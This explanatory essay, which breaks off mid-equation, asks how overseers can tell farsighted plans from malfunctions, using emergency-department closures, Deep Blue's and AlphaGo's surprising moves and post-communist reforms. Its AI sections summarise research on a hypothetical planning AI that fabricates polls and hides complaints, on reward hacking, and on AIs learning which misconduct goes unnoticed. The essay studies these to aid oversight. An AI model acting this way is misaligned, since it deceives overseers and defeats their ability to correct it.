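# Telling farsighted plans from malfunctions when early steps look harmful

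## What an overseer has to decide when a plan starts badly

Many worthwhile plans do harm at first, but so do bad ones. A factory that replaces its machines, for example, loses weeks of output before it gains anything. Whoever can stop a plan must therefore decide whether early harm is part of a good plan or a sign of a bad one, usually before there is enough evidence to be sure. The decision is more urgent with artificial intelligence (AI), because AI systems now do long pieces of work with little supervision and may base their plans on considerations that the people in charge cannot follow.

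An AI's *overseer* is the person, team or system that can approve, stop or change what the AI does. A *farsighted plan* does harm early on, or appears to, but its later gains outweigh that harm by the overseer's standards. A *malfunction* is any fault, wherever it lies, that makes a plan bad by those standards. *Early harm* is any measured or felt worsening that occurs before the plan's promised benefit is due.

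Suppose a hospital network runs six emergency departments and asks an AI how to shorten its queues. The AI proposes closing two and moving their staff to the other four. It predicts that waiting times will rise for six months and then fall below today's level. The network's board, the overseer in this case, agrees. Three months later, waiting times are up, the local papers are angrily criticizing the closures, and the board has to choose between carrying on and reopening the two departments.

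Real closures have gone roughly this way. *Emergency Department Closures and Patient Outcomes* (Ridha, Steiner and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that neighbouring hospitals generally suffered at first and then adapted, within about a year in Sweden and about four years in the United States. In England, merging three departments into one large specialised one led to fewer deaths within 60 days and, by the second year, fewer readmissions. But the studies mostly found harm that faded, and fewer found an improvement on the original situation, which is what the AI promises.

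### What the rise in waits could be

The apparent harm may exist only in the figures. If the four remaining departments start the clock at the door instead of at the reception desk, recorded waits go up even though no patient waits longer. A change in which patients come can have a similar effect. HIQA, the Irish health regulator, found in its *Advice to the Minister for Health* (2025) that patients who reach the emergency department in Limerick, in the west of Ireland, are sicker than those elsewhere, probably because local injury units treat many of the minor cases. Sicker patients take longer to treat. If the network turned its two closed departments into injury units, average times at the other four could rise simply because the quick cases were being treated elsewhere.

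Patients may also really wait longer at first, with the network later gaining more than it lost. Irish hospitals count the patients who lie on trolleys in emergency departments because no bed is free. *An interrupted time-series analysis of the impact of emergency department reconfiguration* (Lynch, Browne and colleagues, 2019) gives these counts for the country's North-East, which closed two small departments in 2009 and 2010. The average weekly count rose from 125 in 2008 to 264 in 2011, then fell to 111 in 2013. By 2015 it was back up to 166, so whether the later gains made up for the early harm depends partly on which year is used to judge.

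A plan's later benefits can outweigh its early harm in total without compensating the people who were harmed. In the Swedish study that Ridha and colleagues describe, the chance of surviving a heart attack fell by 2% for every extra ten kilometres to hospital in the first year after a closure, and then the effect faded. Any later benefits came too late for the patients who died in that year, and a forecast of average waiting times would not have shown their deaths.

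The remaining possibility is that the early harm is real and nothing later makes up for it. In 2009 the Mid-West of Ireland closed three smaller emergency departments and sent their patients to University Hospital Limerick. Planners had calculated that the hospital would need 267 extra beds, but the Irish economy crashed and the closures went ahead without them. The region's trolley count was 40 in 2008, 81 in 2010 and 99 in 2014. In 2025 HIQA still found too few beds and a risk to patients. A 96-bed block has since opened, but the overcrowding continues, according to The Irish Times' *Patient safety risks remain at University Hospital Limerick despite improvements, Hiqa warns* (2026). Beds also mattered at a Dutch hospital, where crowding rose after a neighbouring department closed in 2017 and fell when the hospital added eight beds, according to *Effects of process changes on emergency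 department crowding in a changing world*.

An overseer who compared the two Irish regions early would probably have picked the wrong one to worry about. Lynch and colleagues set the trolley numbers in the twelve months after each region's closures against the earlier trend. The Mid-West drew back towards its trend within the year. The North-East was the exception, with a steep increase that went on for longer, and yet its count was the one that later fell below the starting point. (The comparison is not a clean one. Lynch and colleagues date the Mid-West closures to 2012 and 2013, and on those dates much of the region's increase came before them.)

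### Bugs, mistaken beliefs and wrong goals

A bad plan can have several causes. One is a bug in the program. For example, the software that reads the network's bed counts might read one column twice, so the AI plans for 80 beds where there are 40. Another is a mistaken belief, which the AI can hold even when the software works correctly. It might assume that people with minor complaints will see a family doctor once their nearest emergency department has closed, which sounds reasonable. After one such closure in Finland, the use of emergency services nearby fell by a quarter, but visits to ordinary daytime clinics did not rise. Deaths did not rise either, but Ridha and colleagues think it possible that some people in such places delay care or go without it.

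An AI with a wrong goal may understand the hospitals perfectly well and still aim at something the board does not want. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, makes a similar distinction. It uses "misalignment" for cases where an AI knowingly causes harm that its developers did not intend, and "mistake" for cases where the AI did not know that its action would cause harm. For example, a system that runs a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a line because it does not know that the line needs maintenance.

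One of their invented scenarios of misalignment closely resembles the farsighted plan. An AI helping to plan a new city decides that a single layout is optimal for every neighbourhood. It persuades the city planners to adopt the layout, fabricates polls that show public support and hides the complaints it receives. It knows that most people would dislike the plan, but believes that it is acting in their interest and that they would agree "if they knew better".

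An honest AI could likewise say that people will object to the hospital closures now and be glad of them later. Sincerity does not separate the cases, since Shah and colleagues count an AI as misaligned even when training has taught it to believe sincerely that a harmful action is good. They also offer a less flattering explanation of the city planner: the AI knows that people would still object if they had all the relevant information, but it wants its plan adopted more than it wants a city people like. The planners would see the same polls under either explanation. The case is a malfunction because the AI has replaced their standards with its own and tampered with the evidence that might have alerted them.

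An AI can acquire a goal like this from its training. In *reinforcement learning*, developers let an AI act, reward some of what it does, and adjust it so that it does more of what earned reward. In one explanation that Shah and colleagues give, the city planner had occasionally earned reward for changing people's minds. Rewards are a stand-in for what the developers want, so an AI can earn high reward through conduct that they would not want if they understood it. This is called *reward hacking*. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) describes a simulated claw that people rewarded for grasping a ball. The system learned to put the claw between the ball and the camera, so that it looked as if it was grasping the ball. A hospital AI rewarded for short waits could do something comparable without any trick, because patients who give up and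 stay at home shorten the queue.

Reward hacking is common in current systems. Gui (2026) found in *Coding or Cheating?* that nearly every leading coding model tested tried to find an existing answer instead of working one out, mostly on the hardest problems. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), leading models scored well on the reward they could observe but worse on safety objectives hidden from them, and reinforcement learning did not fix this.

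### How much a bad start says

Suppose that before closing two of its six departments, the board puts the chance that the plan is sound at 70%. The closures send patients to the other four departments whether or not the plan is sound, so waits will very probably rise either way. Say the probability of a rise is 95% if the plan is sound and 90% if it is faulty. (These numbers are made up, and a real board would argue about them.) Out of 1,000 such plans, 700 are sound and 300 are faulty, and waits rise under 665 of the sound ones and 270 of the faulty ones. Once waits have risen, the board knows that its plan is among those 935, of which 665, or 71%, are sound. The rise in waits has therefore increased the board's estimate that the plan is sound by about one percentage point.

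The same sum in terms of odds makes the reason visible:

$$\frac{P(\text{sound} \mid \text{rise})}{P(\text{faulty} \mid \text{rise})} = \frac{0.70}{0.30} \times \frac{0.95}{0.90} \approx 2.46$$

The first fraction is the board's starting opinion. The other fraction contains everything the board has learned from the rise in waits. It is close to 1, so it would hardly change any starting opinion. Seeing waits stay high through the fourth and fifth months adds little, because we would expect that from both kinds of plan too.

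If waits had not risen, 35 sound plans and 30 faulty ones would remain, and the board's confidence should drop from 70% to 54%. The lack of early harm would count against the plan because it would mean the AI was wrong about how the hospitals work. Suppose instead that the AI had predicted no early harm, and that waits rose under only 20% of sound plans but still under 90% of faulty ones. A rise would then cut the board's confidence from 70% to 34%. Early harm is strong evidence against a plan that was not supposed to cause any. If the AI predicted the harm, the board needs some other observation to judge the plan, ideally a discriminating forecast, which is likely to come true if the plan is sound and unlikely to if it is faulty.

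### Stopping too soon and carrying on too long

The board can make a *wrong stop*, ending a plan that would have succeeded, or a *wrong continuation*, carrying on with a plan that will fail. It might try to guard against both errors by setting a limit on how large a rise in waits it will tolerate. Suppose that waits rise by an average of 20 minutes under sound plans and 30 minutes under faulty ones, and that the rises are normally distributed with standard deviations of 12 and 23 minutes. These figures roughly reproduce the 0.95 and 0.90 above. Out of 100 plans, 70 of them sound, the errors would be as follows.

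| Rule | Wrong stops (of 70 sound plans) | Wrong continuations (of 30 faulty plans) |
|---|---|---|
| Stop if waits rise at all | 67 | 3 |
| Stop if they rise by more than 20 minutes | 35 | 10 |
| Stop if they rise by more than 40 minutes | 3 | 20 |
| Never stop before the six months are up | 0 | 30 |

Each step down the table reduces one kind of error and increases the other, so the right limit depends on how much harm each error does. Lowering the limit from 40 minutes to 20 stops ten more faulty plans but also 32 more sound ones, so it makes sense only if wrongly continuing a plan does more than about three times as much damage as wrongly stopping one. That seems unlikely for a closure that the network can reverse, but it is easy to believe for a plan that might kill people or that nobody could undo. Only evidence that better distinguishes faulty plans from sound ones can reduce both errors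 at once.

It is also easier to see afterwards that a plan was wrongly continued than that it was wrongly stopped. Continuing a bad plan leads to long queues and an inquiry. When the board stops a plan that would have worked, the two departments reopen, waits return to their previous level, and nobody sees the shorter queues the plan would have produced. A board that learns from its record will therefore learn mostly from the plans it should have stopped, and will probably start stopping too many.

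Being quick to stop plans that start badly also doesn't protect against plans that start well and do harm later. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (Denton, Davani and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers train AI largely on how satisfied users are in the moment, which reveals little about the effects of months of use. It cites a year-long study of cancer specialists who became more productive with AI at first while their expertise gradually eroded, a decline that none of the rules in the table would have caught.

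### Why a more capable AI makes this harder

Shah and colleagues point out that supervision gets harder as the gap between an AI's abilities and its overseer's widens. The hospital AI may have compared data that no planner has put side by side and found that ambulances from six sites bunch together at shift changes. The board then cannot see where the benefit is supposed to come from, much as professional Go players could not at first see the point of the AlphaGo program's move 37.

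The calculation used for the waiting times also applies to the board's own judgement. A board that understands hospitals about as well as its AI does might object to 20% of sound plans and 80% of faulty ones. If a plan had a 70% chance of being sound, the board's objection lowers that to 37%. But if the AI reasons well beyond the board, the members might object to 70% of sound plans as well as 80% of faulty ones. Their objection then lowers the chance only to 67%, so their unease is weak evidence of a fault, even though it feels as strong as before.

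A more capable AI is less likely to act on mistaken beliefs, and that is a fair reason for the board to start from something higher than 70%. Shah and colleagues name greater capability as a major remedy for mistakes. The same reasoning does not apply to wrong goals. Ngo and colleagues consider an AI that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts what its actions will lead to and one that scores the outcomes. Better predictions make the AI less clumsy, but if the scoring is off, they also make it better at reaching the wrong outcome. In one experiment they describe, a system was trained in a simple game where it needed keys to open boxes, and keys were scarce. When researchers made keys plentiful, it went on competently collecting far more than it could use. Its record in training would have given no warning, because as long as keys were scarce, collecting them and opening boxes called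 for the same behaviour.

Correcting an AI can make its remaining faults harder to find. Ngo and colleagues argue that when supervisors penalise the misconduct they notice, an AI may learn to behave better or may learn which misconduct goes unnoticed, and the supervisors will have trouble telling which it has learned. A hospital board that corrects a very capable AI adviser might therefore receive fewer faulty plans than before but recognise a smaller share of them.

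## Three computer moves that looked like blunders in chess and Go

A chess player who gives up a piece may be preparing an attack or may have blundered, and spectators often can't tell which until several moves later. This is even harder when the player is a program that calculates further ahead than they do. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue made one famous move that experts could not explain at the time, and it came from a bug. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo made several such moves, including an excellent one and one that lost it the game.

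### Deep Blue's 44th move

In May 1997 Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, played six games against IBM's computer Deep Blue in New York. Late in game 1 he was winning, with two pawns close to the far edge of the board, where they could become queens. On its 44th move Deep Blue moved a rook for no apparent purpose. Kasparov advanced a pawn, and IBM's team resigned.

Murray Campbell, who helped design Deep Blue, later blamed the move on a bug, but accounts differ on what the bug did. Campbell told the statistician Nate Silver that the program could not select a move, so a fail-safe picked one at random, according to an account that a reader copied onto the Chessgames page *Deep Blue (Computer)*. He told the radio producer Foo (2014), in *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, that the program was calculating a move to prolong the game and switched to a different one at the last second. The memoir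 of Feng-hsiung Hsu, another of the designers, is closer to the second version. According to the passages that chess programmers discuss with Hyatt in *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?*, Deep Blue was going to give check with the rook but played the losing move instead. Hsu also writes that the same bug, which affected how the program managed its time, had made it lose a pawn in a training game, and that a colleague fixed the bug that night.

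A mismatch in the program's log between the move it chose and the move it played would be very clear evidence of a malfunction, but only IBM had the log.

Silver theorizes that Kasparov took the move for a sign of superior intelligence. In Boyd's retelling, in *Did Kasparov Meet a Superior Intelligence?*, Kasparov spent the evening studying the move with his own chess computer and decided that Deep Blue was calculating at a depth he couldn't match. This supposedly shook him so badly that he lost the match, although he had just won that game.

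Kasparov rejects the superior-intelligence story in his own book, which Collins (2017) reviews in *Garry Kasparov's Deep Thinking*. He writes that he dismissed the move as the sort of inexplicable thing computers do when they are losing, and that game 2 was the one that hurt him. *Man vs Machine*, on his website, tells the story anyway, but his comments in 1997 support the book. *Kasparov versus Deep Blue*, by Schaeffer and Plaat, quotes him a week after the match calling game 2 the decisive one, which had left "a scar in my memory".

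In game 2 Deep Blue passed up a chance to win pawns and instead slowly restricted Kasparov's position, which he did not believe a computer would do. It then made a real mistake that would have let him force a draw, but he resigned without noticing. Campbell guesses that Kasparov assumed the machine was incapable of such an error. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard denies that move 44 contributed to the resignation, but he gave Foo a similar account of Kasparov's state of mind. He said that when a computer has just played brilliantly, "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt". Deep Blue won the match 3½ to 2½. If game 2 had been a draw and the other results had stayed the same, the match would have been tied.

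So the popular story is probably wrong about which move impressed Kasparov, but he does seem to have concluded from one very good move that the next ones were good too.

### AlphaGo's move 37

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. In March 2016, AlphaGo played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, and won the first game. On move 37 of game 2, it placed a stone on the fifth line from the right edge, diagonally next to one of Lee's stones on the fourth line.

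Go players had long thought it a bad exchange to press down on a stone from the fifth line so early in a game, because it invites the opponent to extend along the fourth and take a large, secure strip of territory. In return the attacker gets influence over the centre, which may never prove useful. As with the hospital closures, the loss is immediate and visible and the benefit is speculative. Fan Hui, the European champion, whom AlphaGo had beaten 5–0 the previous October, at first found the move odd and then called it beautiful.

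Google DeepMind puts the chance of anyone using the move at 1 in 10,000. That figure comes from a part of AlphaGo called the policy network, which DeepMind trained on the games of strong human players to predict what such a player would do next. It measures how human a move is, and AlphaGo uses it to decide where to look first. Leaving out some detail, the program searches by repeatedly examining whichever move has the highest value of

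$$Q + c \, P \, \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+n}$$

Here $Q$ is how well the move has turned out in the continuations examined so far, $P$ is the policy network's probability for the move, $n$ is how often the program has already examined it, $N$ is the total for all moves in that position, and $c$ is a constant. The exploration bonus for a move with a $P$ of 1 in 10,000 is a thousandth of the bonus for a move with a $P$ of 1 in 10. The search can select the less probable move only if the first few examinations of it go extremely well, giving it a $Q$ high enough to offset its low $P$. Bailey likewise concludes in *Was AlphaGo's Move 37 Inevitable?* that move 37's estimated value must have been very high to overcome so low a probability.

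Later in the game, fighting spread into the centre, where the stone turned out to be well placed, and Lee resigned after 211 moves. Professionals then began to reconsider moves that they had been taught to avoid. (One training method proposed for AI, which a later section examines, would probably never produce a move like this.)

### AlphaGo's mistake at move 79

AlphaGo had already won the match by taking the first three games, and it was ahead in game 4 when Lee, on move 78, wedged a stone between two of AlphaGo's in the middle of the board. The policy network gave this move the same probability of 1 in 10,000, according to the Goethe-Institut's *Machine learning*. AlphaGo replied badly, its position collapsed, and some of its later moves looked pointless even to amateurs. After game 2, commentators reasonably wondered whether these moves were part of a strategy too deep for them to see.

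AlphaGo's apparent blunder was a real mistake, not strategy. Hassabis, who runs DeepMind, records in his diary of the match, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (2016), that the mistake came at move 79, straight after Lee's wedge. He explained on Twitter during the game that AlphaGo's estimate of its chance of winning had been about 70% at move 79 and did not plunge until around move 87.

The estimate comes from a second network, the value network, which calculates how likely AlphaGo is to win from a given position. DeepMind trained it on games AlphaGo had played against itself. From the final results, it learned which positions tend to lead to a win when both sides play like AlphaGo. This may be why its estimate was slow to change. If AlphaGo would hardly ever consider a move like Lee's, its practice games would contain few of the positions that follow from one, and the network would have had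 little chance to learn that they were dangerous.

A program that gives itself a 70% chance of winning should still lose three games in ten, so the defeat alone does not show that the estimate was wrong. The delay is a more serious problem, because AlphaGo made four moves, 79 to 85, while its estimate still showed a comfortable lead, and those were the moves when intervening could have helped. The search and the estimate relied on the same networks, so whatever AlphaGo missed when it chose move 79 was probably also missing from its estimate of how well that move had worked.

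The estimate would still have been useful to the commentators. AlphaGo played its strangest moves after the estimate had collapsed, and a program that rates its position as lost tends to play moves that work only if the opponent makes an elementary error. Anyone who saw the estimate would have known by then that AlphaGo was in trouble and that its odd moves were not a plan. It would not have settled the same question about the earlier move that had lost the game.

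### What an observer could have used at the time

How strange a move looks barely helps to tell these cases apart. The policy network rated AlphaGo's best-known move and Lee's as equally improbable, and a random move will usually look strange too.

A record of wins is a better guide, but in Seoul it was misleading. At move 37 AlphaGo had beaten Lee once. By move 79 it had beaten him three times and had made one of the most admired moves in the history of Go, so observers had the most reason to trust it when it went wrong. A record of past faults would have been more useful. Deep Blue's team had one that Kasparov lacked. Weeks before the match, they had watched the program throw away a pawn for no reason and thought they had fixed the cause, so they could recognise the fault when it recurred.

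If Hsu is right that Deep Blue played a move other than the one it had chosen, checking the program's calculations could have revealed the bug. The same check could not have distinguished AlphaGo's move 37 from its move 79, because AlphaGo chose both deliberately and its estimate was favourable both times.

A second program can provide an assessment that does not share the first one's blind spots. In New York, the organisers used a commercial program called Fritz to analyse the games for the audience. Schaeffer and Plaat report that its assessment of game 1 differed greatly from the experts' and reportedly from Deep Blue's. A program like Fritz could easily have detected that move 44 lost at once. But an observer who relied on Fritz would also have mistaken Deep Blue's best play, in game 2, for a malfunction. In notes from 1997 that Friedel (2014), in *The Man vs. The Machine documentary*,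 reprints, the grandmaster John Nunn remarked that Fritz and most other programs would have taken the pawns that Deep Blue declined in that game.

A better second opinion came later, when Hyatt gave his own program, Crafty, the position in which Deep Blue had made its most disputed quiet move of game 2. On hardware about 15 years newer, Crafty first chose to win material, then switched to Deep Blue's move within about half a minute. The match log shows that Deep Blue had made the same switch after a deeper search cut its score for the greedy move from 55 to 32, below the quiet move's 37. In 2016, no Go program could provide a comparable check on AlphaGo. It had won 494 of 495 test games against the other leading programs, so their disagreement with one of its moves would have been very weak evidence of a mistake. An overseer of the most capable AI available would have the same problem, unless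 it could consult a second AI of similar ability that had learned in a different way.

Waiting to see whether Deep Blue's move 44 was a blunder took little time, because the game ended one move later. AlphaGo's moves took much longer to judge, and even the result of a whole game is weak evidence about any single move. In game 5, commentators compared AlphaGo's move 48 to its mistake in game 4, but Hassabis allows that it might have been creative and effective. AlphaGo won after 280 moves, but it could have won because of move 48 or in spite of it. After move 79 in game 4, waiting also meant finding out too late, because AlphaGo had already lost its lead when its estimate of its chances fell.

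### Why games are an easy case

Chess and Go offer unusually good conditions for judging such moves. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue*, Campbell said that people expect computers to do well at chess because it is well defined, with fixed rules, moves and goals, and all the information is on the board. Everyone also agrees on who has won, whereas supporters and critics of a hospital closure may disagree for years about whether it worked, even when they have the same figures.

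The rules also leave little room for a wrong goal. Deep Blue had a bug and AlphaGo had in effect a mistaken belief, but both programs had the goals their makers intended. Spectators still misread some of AlphaGo's moves because they judged them by a slightly different goal. AlphaGo maximises its probability of winning, regardless of the margin, so when it is ahead it will give up territory to make the win safer. Spectators who counted territory saw these moves as mistakes. An AI whose goal nobody has been able to write down should be even easier to misread than AlphaGo, whose goal is public and can be written in one line.

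Mistakes in games also do little harm. Nobody needed to stop AlphaGo in game 4, because it had already won the match, and DeepMind learned from the defeat. Its engineers could set up the position after move 78 again as often as they liked, whereas a hospital board can't undo the closure's effects on its patients and try again. In June 2016 Aja Huang, one of the engineers, reported that an improved version now answered Lee's move correctly and kept its lead.

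### Teaching grandmasters AlphaZero's ideas

Observers who can't judge an unfamiliar move might be able to learn how. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues tested this in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (PNAS, 2025). AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess entirely by playing against itself, so it could arrive at ideas that no person had taught it.

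The researchers looked for such ideas inside the network. For a given chess position they took the line of play that AlphaZero preferred and a line that it had considered and rejected. They recorded the network's internal activity, a long list of numbers $z$, at each step $t$ of both lines. A concept, in their sense, is a direction $v$ in that space of numbers along which the preferred line always scores at least as high as the rejected one:

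$$v \cdot z_t^{\text{preferred}} \;\ge\; v \cdot z_t^{\text{rejected}} \quad \text{for every } t$$

Because the condition covers a whole sequence of moves, it can pick out plans as well as features of a single position. Many directions satisfy it, but most are useless. The researchers kept those that occur in AlphaZero's games but that human games do not account for well. They also required each concept to be teachable to an earlier, weaker version of AlphaZero, which had to choose the right moves more often in new positions after training on examples of the concept.

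Four leading grandmasters then each tried to solve a dozen or so puzzles built around three or four of the concepts. Next they studied the lines that AlphaZero had calculated for examples of those concepts, and finally tried new puzzles on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Correct before studying | Correct after studying |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0% | 42% |
| B | 33% | 58% |
| C | 25% | 42% |
| D | 38% | 44% |

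All four improved, although the last gain amounts to about one puzzle. With only four people and no comparison group that practised without seeing AlphaZero's lines, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from getting used to the puzzles. Although all four are among the best players alive, three still got fewer than half the puzzles right at the end. An overseer's task is easier in one respect, because the overseer only has to judge a move the AI has already proposed, and people can often see the point of an idea they would never have found.

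The overseer's task is harder in another respect. The right answer to every puzzle was the move AlphaZero preferred, so the grandmasters never had to spot a case where AlphaZero was wrong. A grandmaster might have done better in the final round just by learning to prefer the odder-looking of two moves. A version of the study closer to the overseer's problem would include positions like the one after Lee's move 78, where the program's choice is both strange and bad.

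## Market reforms after communism and the claim that things get worse first

Communist rule ended across Eastern Europe and the Soviet Union between 1989 and 1991, and new governments began turning planned economies into market ones. Many experts told them to expect a *J-curve*, a path that first falls below its starting point and later rises above it. Output fell almost everywhere. By 1996 Poland was producing more than it had in 1989, but Russia's output in 2000 was still about a third below its 1989 level. Where elections were free, the voters were the overseer and, like the hospital board, had to decide while output was still down whether to let the plan continue.

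### Why output should fall before it rises

Przeworski (1991), in *The political dynamics of economic reform*, argued that market reforms inevitably reduce a country's total consumption for a time. Prices jump when the government stops controlling them. Stronger competition leaves workers and machines idle. An economy also uses its resources less efficiently while its whole structure is changing.

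The losses come early because old firms can shrink much faster than new ones can grow. Sachs (1991), an American economist who helped design several of the region's reforms, writes in *Crossing the Valley of Tears in East European Reform* that much of Polish industry made goods for the Soviet Union and that its classic definition of marketing was "Load the train, ship it East". Once the government frees prices and cuts subsidies, a factory that made such goods pays more for energy and materials and may have no buyers for its products. It can lay off half its workers in a month. The firms that might hire them still have to find premises, customers and credit, and in 1990 few banks in the region knew how to judge a loan application.

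Some invented numbers show how this produces a J. Suppose state firms produce 90 units a year and private firms 10. After the reform, state firms' output falls to 70, 55, 45 and finally 40 units in successive years, while private firms grow by 35% a year. Total output falls from 100 to about 84 in the first year and 70 in the third, then climbs back to 100 in the sixth. If private firms grow by only 15% a year, total output is still at 63 in the sixth year, so the reform has failed, at least so far. But in the first year total output is about 82 instead of 84, a gap that a bad harvest could easily hide. The growth rate of private firms is therefore a better early sign of whether the reform is working than total output.

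Sachs called the period of losses a "valley of tears", borrowing the phrase from the sociologist Ralf Dahrendorf, and expected it to last several years. He worried that voters would not wait that long. Two years after Ludwig Erhard freed West Germany's prices in 1948, people attacked him for creating mass unemployment, though he later became famous as the father of the country's economic miracle. Poland's reformers faced an election in October 1991, less than two years after they had started.

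The costs also fall heavily on groups that can organise, such as coal miners and workers in heavy industry. The benefits, such as stable money and full shops, are spread across the whole population, and few people demonstrate for them. Many scholars concluded that a reforming government needed protection from the public until enough people had gained to defend the reforms. In effect, they wanted to weaken the public's power, as overseer, to stop the plan when it would look worst. This is good advice only if the plan is sound, and the overseer is still trying to find out whether it is.

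### Poland and Russia, 1989 to 2000

Poland freed most of its prices at the start of 1990 and Russia at the start of 1992. The table gives each country's real output as a percentage of its 1989 level, calculated from official growth rates and rounded. Other estimates differ by a few points.

| Year | Poland | Russia |
|---|---|---|
| 1989 | 100 | 100 |
| 1990 | 88 | 97 |
| 1991 | 82 | 92 |
| 1992 | 84 | 79 |
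| 1993 | 88 | 72 |
| 1994 | 92 | 63 |
| 1995 | 99 | 60 |
| 1996 | 105 | 58 |
| 1997 | 112 | 59 |
| 1998 | 117 | 56 |
| 1999 | 122 | 59 |
| 2000 | 127 | 65 |

Poland's reform began two years before Russia's, so it is fairer to measure each country's output from the last year before its own reform. On that basis, Poland lost 18% in its first two years and Russia 22%, a difference too small to support much of a conclusion. The two economies diverged only in the third year, when Poland grew by almost 3% (in 1992) and Russia shrank by about 13% (in 1994). A comparison by calendar date made Poland look like the failure, because at the beginning of 1992 it had lost 18% of its output and Russia only 8%.

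The promises made in Poland and Russia were also too similar to distinguish the two cases. In October 1991 Boris Yeltsin, the Russian president, told his parliament that life would get worse for everyone for about six months and start improving by the autumn of 1992. Sachs, writing at about the same time, expected Poland's finance minister, Leszek Balcerowicz, to be remembered as the father of an economic miracle if the reforms had time to work. Poles and Russians who complained about falling output in 1992 would both have heard that it was temporary.

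Evidence other than output was more useful. By mid-1991, Sachs could report that Poland's chronic shortages had ended after forty years and that hundreds of thousands of new shops and businesses had opened. Exports to the West were rising quickly. Prices had jumped when the controls ended, but inflation had come down to about 2 or 3% a month. These changes were much more likely if the reform was working than if it was failing. In Russia, consumer prices rose about 26-fold during 1992, partly because the central bank kept lending newly created money to state firms. An observer at the end of 1992 therefore had good reason to be more hopeful about Poland than about Russia, although output alone would not have justified this.

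The same signs could also mislead. Sachs saw them in Bulgaria, where he praised a "very bold" programme for making progress that few people had noticed. Five years later Bulgaria's banks collapsed and it went through hyperinflation. The same article also described alarming problems in Poland that a sceptic could have used to make a respectable case. Managers of state firms were making private deals with themselves, and some bankrupted their firms on purpose to buy them back cheaply. In the year after Poland passed a privatisation law, it sold shares to the public in fewer than ten of its about eight thousand state enterprises.

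The output figures were also hard to interpret. Soviet trade collapsed in 1991, far more completely than anyone had expected, and this would have hurt Polish factories whether the reform was good or bad. Many factories kept producing at the normal rate and stored the unsold goods until their money ran out. Statisticians count unsold goods as output, so for a while the figures left out some of the damage. The figures also made the decline look worse than it was by missing many new private businesses that were too small or too informal for official surveys to find.

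### The countries that reformed most

Two countries are too few to show whether more reform means a deeper fall, as the J-curve argument implies. In *Winners Take All*, Hellman (1998) compared countries across the region, leaving out six affected by war. He sorted them into four groups using World Bank scores for how far each country had freed its domestic prices, opened its foreign trade and let private firms into its markets. The table gives each group's average output in 1994 and average rise in the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same income and 100 when one person has all of it.

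| Group | Output in 1994 (1989 = 100) | Rise in Gini, 1987–88 to 1993–94 |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced reformers (such as Poland and Hungary) | 83 | 18% |
| High intermediate (such as Estonia and Bulgaria) | 65 | 43% |
| Low intermediate (such as Russia) | 57 | 53% |
| Slow reformers (such as Belarus) | 72 | 30% |

The region as a whole roughly followed the first part of a J-curve, with average growth of −4.5% in 1990 and −17.7% in 1992 before a gradual recovery began. But the economies of the countries that reformed most shrank least and recovered soonest, and countries that had reformed partway had the worst losses.

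Unemployment fitted the J-curve argument better. It was considerably higher in reforming countries than in the slowest reformers, and within the former Soviet Union it was highest in the Baltic states, which reformed most. But the Czech Republic reformed thoroughly and had low unemployment, while Albania and Romania reformed less and had higher unemployment. The figures count only people who registered as unemployed, and Hellman warns that they are unreliable.

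He also warns that his comparisons do not prove cause, and they could mislead in several ways. The advanced reformers may have had an easier start. Hungary had been experimenting with markets for years before 1989, and countries differed greatly in how much they depended on Soviet trade. Causation could also run backwards, since a government whose economy is holding up will find it easier to keep reforming. The slow reformers probably look better in the table than they should, because a country that postpones reform may postpone its losses until after 1994. Ukraine's output, for example, kept falling until the end of the decade. Hellman cites three economists who allowed for some basic differences between countries and found no direct statistical link between the extent of reform and the loss of output. That is still a problem for the J-curve argument, which predicts larger losses where reform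 went further.

### Resistance from the early winners

Voters in six of the eleven countries in Hellman's top two groups replaced a reforming government with a more cautious one, but the reforms survived. Between 1989 and 1994, only two of the World Bank's reform scores fell anywhere in the region, each from 0.9 to 0.8 on a scale with a maximum of 1. Some of the new governments went further than the old ones. Hungary and Lithuania brought in tough measures against inflation after socialists won their elections.

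Reform also went furthest where governments were easiest to remove. Poland had seven prime ministers between 1990 and 1997, while most of the slow reformers kept the same president throughout. The region's experience therefore gave little support to the advice to protect reformers from the public. Voters' patience appears to have kept reforms going, but some of that effect may have come from outside pressure. Governments that hoped to join the European Community or borrowed from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) had reasons to continue whatever their voters thought.

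The opposition that mattered came mostly from people who had already gained from the early reforms and wanted to stop there, without going back to communism. Suppose a government frees foreign trade but keeps the domestic price of oil low. A manager who can get oil at the low price can sell it abroad at the world price and keep the difference. Freeing the oil price as well would help the country but end the manager's profit. Similarly, bankers who profited from high inflation opposed attempts to control it, and new owners who were stripping their firms of assets opposed laws that would have made them answerable to shareholders.

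The early winners faced the reverse of the J-curve. Their incomes rose steeply at first and would fall as reform went on, so they supported reform until the next step threatened their gains. Because they were few and their gains were large, they were far better at lobbying than the pensioners and workers who bore the losses. In Russia, the share of income going to the richest fifth rose by 20 percentage points, compared with an average of 2.8 points among the advanced reformers.

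If Hellman is right, a country can stay at the low point of the curve because the people with most influence prefer it. That would also mean that stopping a plan partway does not always reverse its effects. The hospital board could reopen its two departments and get roughly the old waiting times back, but in Hellman's table, the countries that stopped or slowed partway did worse than both those that carried on and those that had hardly begun. An overseer with doubts about such a plan might do least harm by acting on them before it starts.

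### When bad news counts as good news

Stokes's *Public Opinion of Market Reforms* introduces studies of six new democracies where some people rallied to the government when times were hard, because they took hardship now as a sign of prosperity later. Mass unemployment was one of the few hardships that people would not accept. Other people expected a disaster when times were good. Both reactions differ from what political scientists used to assume, which was that voters expect recent economic trends to continue and so vote against the government if the economy has got worse.

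Part of the difficulty is that voters cannot see what they most need to know. Stokes writes the change in the economy, $e$, as

$$e = g + s$$

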